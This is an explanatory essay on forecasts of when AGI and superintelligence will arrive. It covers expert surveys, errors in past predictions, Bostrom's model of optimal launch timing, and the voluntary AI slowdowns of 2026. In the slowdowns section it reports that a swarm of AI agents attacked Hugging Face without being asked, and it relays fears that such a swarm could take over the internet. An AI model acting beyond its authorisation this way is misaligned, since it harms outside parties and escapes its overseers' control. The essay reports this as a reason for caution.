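A 2022 forecasting tournament left it to Bostrom to judge what counts as AGI, asking participants when he would affirm that it exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could revise them. By the end, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates had shrunk by 42%, while the spread of the experts' had roughly tripled.

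### The few answers about superintelligence

Most surveys that touch on superintelligence ask how soon it would follow human-level AI. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also gave a median of 10% for a similar question. In the 2016 survey, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought this unlikely or quite unlikely.

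A more recent pilot study asked how likely it was that AI progress in the next few years could compress the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives median answers of 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Such a threefold speed-up could bring superintelligence sooner, but it could also happen without leading to superintelligence.

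The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a question closer to superintelligence, about how much AI will affect society by 2040. The top level of its scale is for changes comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave that level an average chance of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Superintelligence might well cause changes that large, but it might not have done so by 2040 if people kept it under tight control.

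Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 researchers in an online poll between 1 and 9 October 2026 when they expected superintelligence to arrive. It defined superintelligence as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, about 21% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25 years.

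The same researchers expected AGI much sooner. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. 22% thought it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 6%, or six people, thought superintelligence already existed.

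## How far expert dates can be trusted

Surveys show when researchers expect human-level AI, but not whether they are good at predicting it. To find out, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, took a collection of 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from the 1950s, and analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had commissioned the collection.

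### Ninety-five predictions

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. A few people had predicted only the arrival of superintelligence, or of something short of human-level AI, and he used those dates unchanged. By these rules, Goertzel's supposed range of 2020 to 2040 becomes 2030, and the 2020 to 2100 on his website becomes 2060.

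Some of the statements were hard to convert into dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection, compares someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" with someone who expects it "within about 100 years". The two probably mean much the same thing, but if the second statement counts as a range, its midpoint is only 50 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Of the 95 predictions they studied, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the late 1980s, had much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that newer predictions might well contain the same mistakes.

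The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed by then was wrong, and would have been even if human-level AI had arrived in 2013. The collection does show that "about twenty years" was a popular answer in several different decades, and human-level AI can't have been twenty years away in all of them.

### A misread column

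The best-known claim in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. One column did record whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's trust in experts. Grace reports in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this column as a list of experts, and that they agreed this was a mistake.

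The column classed Bostrom, a philosopher, as an expert and Goertzel, who builds AI systems, as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were in both groups because they only sometimes gave reasons for their dates.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the field each person worked in.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
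| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, though the numbers are small (54% of the AGI researchers is seven of 13 people). People who think AGI is close are more likely to spend their careers on it, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more.

Armstrong thought the tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years had survived in every group except "others". But it looks weaker than before. In the original data, 36% of the predictions fell within a ten-year band, and the same share now spans about fifteen years.

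AI Impacts also cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, survey results that had been counted as one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. This left 65 predictions. The median date was still 2030 by Armstrong's rules. When AI Impacts instead recorded the first year by which each person implied that AI would more likely than not exist, the median was 2037. For predictions made since 2000, it was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

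They also compared these public statements with surveys of similar people, which tended to give dates about a decade later. For example, when Goertzel and his colleagues surveyed the AGI researchers at his 2009 conference, the median date was 2040. People with a surprising date have more reason to announce it, and journalists have more reason to print it. A reader who knows only the dates in the news will therefore probably think researchers expect AI sooner than they do.

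### Dates within a lifetime

People may also predict that a technology will arrive in time because they hope it will save them from dying. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that each predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired, turned this into the Maes-Garreau law, that people tend to predict exciting technologies for the last years they can expect to be alive. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly reported that nobody kept Maes's data.

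Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of these (22%) put human-level AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts compared people's ages with how long they expected to wait for human-level AI. If the law held, older people would expect a shorter wait, but the correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

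The law may still be true of predictions about copying a mind into a computer or about a singularity. Either might keep people alive, which a human-level AI wouldn't necessarily do. Neither test covers those predictions very well. But the law doesn't explain Goertzel's current estimate, because he expects AGI in about 2029 and doesn't turn seventy until December 2036.

### Few chances to learn

An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI in 2045 may make only one such prediction in his career, and he may have retired before anyone can check it. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. After a few years, she has given a 70% chance of rain hundreds of times and can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days.

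Psychologists have found that experts do best at tasks that they repeat often, that give quick feedback, and that can be broken into parts. Armstrong and Sotala point out that predicting when human-level AI will arrive has almost none of these advantages. Years of research can teach someone a great deal about which methods work, but they provide no practice at predicting the date of a future invention.

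Predicting when superintelligence will arrive would be easier if it needed only a known amount of ordinary work. Video game companies often finish late, but they are seldom wrong by decades, because they have made games before. Nobody has a comparable way to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. Superintelligence may be even harder to date, because AI researchers may not know which ideas they are missing, whereas mathematicians know what they are trying to prove.

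Many forecasters treat AI as a problem that mostly requires work rather than new ideas, without showing that it is. Those who base their dates on hardware assume that the necessary ideas will be ready when the computers are. Goertzel claimed in 2018 that researchers already had the core algorithms, which, if true, would justify treating AGI as mostly a matter of work.

Choosing experts by their credentials is also hard. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, with Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who thought they were far too hopeful. By any reasonable standard, the scientists' predictions should have been more reliable, because they knew the technology and he was an outsider, but Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to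 the truth. Because he refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, their survey lacked a person with an unusually good record, although being right about the 1960s doesn't make him right about superintelligence.

Forecasters can't necessarily be trusted to judge their own predictions either. Volunteers who assessed the predictions in one of Kurzweil's books found that they had held up surprisingly well, but his own assessment was very inaccurate.

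### What a published range can hide

In a January 2002 message, *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave 2005 to 2020 as his dates for the singularity, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". He has explained that he got the outer dates by starting with his real guess, the inner range, and moving both ends outward until a singularity outside them no longer seemed very likely to him.

Most forecasters publish only the outer range. A reader who sees "2005 to 2020" might think the forecaster found fifteen years of uncertainty in the evidence. In this case, Yudkowsky had used weak evidence to make a guess half as wide, and the rest was a margin for error. Such a margin may not help much if the guess is badly wrong, and both of his ranges have passed.

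Someone quoting an expert may even reduce a range to a single year. Kelly's list of predicted dates for the singularity gives 2005 for Yudkowsky, which is the first year of his outer range. It gives 2004 for Bostrom. Kelly may have taken that from Bostrom's 1998 paper, where it is the earliest year given for a supercomputer to match the brain, but Bostrom never predicted a singularity for that year.

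If Goertzel ever gave the range "2020 to 2040", it could be his real guess or a narrower guess with several years added to each end.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The old predictions of human-level AI that failed all gave dates that were too early, because a date that is too late can't be proven wrong until human-level AI arrives. Forecasts of smaller steps can be proven wrong in either direction, and many recent ones gave dates that were too late.

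In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and events they expected in six months took between six and eighteen months.

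| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
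| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies | Todd | $225 billion | May be too high |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has gained only two points but has doubled. If it keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 32% in eighteen months, while someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 10%.

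The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Mathematicians have not finished checking the solution, which could take years, but AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October.

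Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute found the same kind of error. In 2022 the institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%.

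These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because all of them depended on language models improving quickly. A forecaster who was wrong about that was bound to be wrong several times. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So forecasters don't underestimate new technology in general, and nobody can correct an AI forecast just by assuming that technology arrives earlier than forecasters expect.

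The second study used the institute's standing panel. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. There were only 15 hard problems, so the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The problems also change every few months, which may be why Todd's figure for the same test is 53%.

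### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

Other forecasters did much better. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the 2025 forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated public interest in AI.

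These people expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath a year earlier than Todd expected it to score 32%, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel he had joined. So only some groups of forecasters underestimated AI, and whether they did also depends on the test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that AI researchers gave in 2016 for 32 milestones, and at first sight the results were "just right".

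The story in *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed in their story. They later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Progress can thus be a third slower than forecast and still put the predicted date off by only a year or two, if that date was only a few years away.

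### From test scores to superintelligence

If the people who are best at forecasting test scores were also best at predicting when superintelligence will arrive, anyone could find the most accurate forecasters and adopt their dates.

The 2022 tournament gives little support for this. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. This doesn't directly test predictions of dates, and most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. The same problem now arises with AI forecasting systems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, they equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to unusual ones.

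Forecasting superintelligence is also quite different from forecasting a test score. Forecasters can start from a test's current score and recent trend, and someone will check their answer on a set date. Superintelligence has no score, and its date depends on how long the step from human-level AI takes, for which there is no record. The researchers in the 2016 survey seemed to do well on the 32 milestones, but they also gave dates 77 years apart for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation, and those dates can't both be right.

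Suppose a forecaster tried to correct her superintelligence date using her past errors. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, roughly five years after his forecast, and it came close in about one. If she had made the same mistake and divided all her waiting times by five, her forecast for superintelligence would move from 25 years away to five. But Todd, like most forecasters, also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Dividing that waiting time by five would have made the forecast wrong. To choose a correction, she would have to know whether superintelligence is more like a high test score or a changed economy.

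The panel's errors still give some reason to doubt its late dates. In spring 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert thought it would take until 2030 to reach 8 hours. That implies a doubling about every 20 months, while estimates of the actual doubling time have ranged from about four to seven months. The experts also expected a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR reported one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

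The same experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century. If they based that date on an expectation of slow progress on tasks like METR's, it is probably too late. If they think AGI depends mainly on something these tasks don't measure, the error matters less.

A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament settles whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Both groups will score almost perfectly if he hasn't and very badly if he has, with Brier scores of about 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts. Either way, the result won't show much about which group is better.

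### Seven years without arrival

Goertzel's supposed range began in 2020, and some readers may think the years since then already count against it. An example shows how much, using illustrative numbers because Goertzel never said how likely he thought each year was.

Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2020 to the start of 2040, and another spreads his evenly from the start of 2020 to the start of 2100. Superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2026. Each forecaster then removes the seven years that have passed and spreads the full 100% evenly over the remaining years.

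| | 2020 to 2040 | 2020 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each year, at first | 5% | 1.25% |
| Median, at first | Start of 2030 | Start of 2060 |
| Probability placed on the first seven years | 35% | 8.75% |
| Years left | 13 | 73 |
| Median after no arrival | Mid-2033 | Mid-2063 |
| Probability for 2027 after no arrival | 7.7% | 1.4% |

Both medians move later by three and a half years, half the time that has passed. As with Nilsson's estimate for HLMI, a later median doesn't mean the forecaster made a mistake. Both forecasters also now give each remaining year a higher probability than before.

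The seven years say little against either range because both forecasters thought it likely that nothing would arrive in them. The first gave this a 65% chance and the second about 91%. Someone who began by thinking the two ranges equally believable should now favour the longer one, but only slightly, at

0.9125 ÷ (0.9125 + 0.65) ≈ 58%.

The evidence would be much stronger against a short range. A forecaster who spread her probability evenly over 2020 to 2028 gave only a one in eight chance of reaching 2027 without superintelligence. The evidence against the range of 2020 to 2040 will also strengthen with each year that passes without superintelligence. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, the person who began undecided should give the longer range a probability of 80%.

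This calculation uses only the fact that the machine isn't here yet. Forecasters have also seen what AI learned to do in those years, which may reasonably change their dates by much more than three and a half years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved from 2061 to 2042, even though eight years had passed without such machines.

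## Whether the date is to be predicted or chosen

Companies and governments can change when superintelligence arrives. They can spend more to get it sooner or agree to delay it. So there are three separate questions: when superintelligence *could* arrive if everyone worked on it as fast as possible, when it *will* arrive, and when it *ought* to arrive.

A person can consistently believe that superintelligence could arrive in 2029, that it will arrive in 2033 because governments will slow the companies down, and that it should wait until 2045. Goertzel's ten years "if we really, really try" was an estimate of when a singularity could come.

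### Goertzel's case for going faster

Goertzel told Shapira that he began his research out of curiosity and later became somewhat convinced that beneficial superintelligence may be "the only way to stop our species from annihilating itself". He also thinks it could cure ageing and end scarcity. If he is right, each year of delay means the deaths of people it could have saved and another year in which humanity might destroy itself.

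Whether this justifies hurrying depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Goertzel expects AGI to turn out better if many groups develop it openly than if a few companies, governments or armies control it. He also thinks a superintelligence might very probably converge on compassionate values, even if it started out "kind of nasty". But he said he had tried to convince himself of this and hadn't quite managed it. Given that doubt, a slower approach could be worthwhile if people used the time to make a good outcome more likely.

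Goertzel once remarked that people might throttle AGI for a while to make a beneficial singularity more likely. This is consistent with his desire for speed if the throttling starts only once somebody has an AGI to study. A chapter heading in the debate with Shapira gives his view of alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want) as "just good parenting", which would require an AGI to exist first. Throttling would be difficult in the decentralized projects he favours, though, because they have no single owner who can decide to stop.

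### Bostrom's best time to launch

Bostrom has warned that haste is dangerous, but he also thinks never developing superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe. He uses that term for an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, so a permanent ban could count as one even if it killed nobody.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to work out how long people should wait. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence, if it goes well, to cure disease and ageing. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play roulette are safe.

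In his simplest model, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

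(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Even when the risk is 96%, just under the 97% limit, people may do better to wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 80% chance of going well, which is a loss of 0.8 ÷ 40, or 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and in Bostrom's model the best delay is about eight months.

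*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, since the first year of waiting gains 5 points and loses only about 1.25. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, which is also the level at which people should launch if the risk starts at 20%. The table gives more of the paper's delays, counted from when a launch becomes possible.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
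|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The delays are short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small.

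Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a real AGI to examine. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research cuts it by 5% a year until AGI exists. The risk then falls by 70% a year for about four months and by 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows again. The best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years after reaching AGI. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the model would be to reach it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it is close to Goertzel's combination of speed and throttling.

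### The people the model leaves out

The main criticism of the model is that it counts only people alive now, so it gives no weight to the people who would never be born if a launch killed everyone. Bostrom says in the title that the paper is about existing people, and he doesn't claim that theirs are the only interests that matter. He also says that voters and governments usually care little about people who might live thousands of years from now, which may be true but doesn't show that they are right.

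Counting future people could change the answer a great deal. Suppose the only goal is for humanity to survive, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of destroying it each year until superintelligence removes them. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, people should wait until it is about 1%, which takes roughly 28 years instead of eight months. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, and another year of exposure to the other dangers would add about as much. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely.

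People alive today would also disagree about the date. If the risk again falls by a tenth each year, then under the constant death rates that the model assumes, someone with ten years left should accept a launch at a risk of up to about 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until the risk is about 13%. A company that launches superintelligence decides for both of these people and everyone else, unlike a heart patient, who decides only for himself.

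The result also depends on how much people value a very long life. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years. Bostrom also suggests that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

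In his working paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version he posted on a discussion forum, he calls the same claim "plausible", which fits these results better.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited this attack and AI's growing role in building better AI as reasons to slow down. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

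Amodei hadn't supported a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Bostrom prefers a late pause to an early one for a similar reason.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused its training for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September it temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also halted the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November Anthropic said it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. ABC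 News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The companies' pauses have therefore been voluntary.

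In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and to raise that limit as safety measures improve. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. But *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) also quotes them as considering it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

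### Reading a forecast after a pause

The AI Futures Project's median date of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher assumes that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so it is an estimate of when one could arrive. Predicting when one will arrive also requires estimating how much people will slow AI development.

The slowdowns so far should make little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, if the practice lasted throughout the takeoff. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months,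 and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

A serious chance of a longer slowdown would matter much more. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will impose a two-year slowdown at the start of 2027, and a 60% chance that nobody will slow down. The first two columns of figures show her probabilities, invented for this example, for a superhuman AI researcher in each case, and the last column combines them.

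| By the end of | If nobody slows down | If there is a two-year slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 0% | 36% |
| 2028 | 80% | 0% | 48% |
| 2029 | 90% | 60% | 78% |

Her median without a slowdown is in late 2027, but her overall median is in January 2029.

If the two-year slowdown happens and the AI researcher arrives in 2029, the 2027 forecast may still have been right about what was possible. But if companies' only pauses are like Anthropic's, which last only days or weeks, and the forecast is wrong by two years, the error is mostly in the forecast.

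A two-year pause might delay superintelligence by less than two years. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance very quickly afterward. A forecast of an early arrival can also turn out wrong partly because it alarms people into slowing down.

### Whether anyone can choose

If several groups are racing to build superintelligence, it will arrive when the fastest group that doesn't stop builds it. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the leading company stopped, another would probably catch up within months. Chinese companies might take up to a year to catch up if every American company stopped. By these figures, a slowdown in America alone could gain at most about half of Amodei's "year or two" before America lost its lead.

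Amodei wants to extend that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence pushes other companies to race too.

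Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to make the risk very small. He thinks it would take many years, which probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

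People who want coordination reply that companies and countries race partly because each expects the others to. Suppose two companies would rather both slow down than race, but neither wants to slow down alone. They could both slow down if each could check that the other was doing so. Amodei's outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, could help them check. Altman has promised to let such evaluators into OpenAI. The company complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

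Being able to check whether the other side has slowed down doesn't help if one side would rather win than slow down together, because learning that its rival has slowed down gives it a better chance of winning. Trump's remark suggests that he sees the race this way. According to Alberto, China replied to Amodei by calling his proposal a "Cold War playbook".

The companies also disagree about who should enforce a slowdown. OpenAI proposes standards that the companies would agree on among themselves, while Anthropic wants the law to set them. OpenAI hasn't said who would check that companies keep to the limits or what would happen to one that didn't, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

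A company that slows down may lose less than it expects. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, although investors may have had other reasons to buy them.
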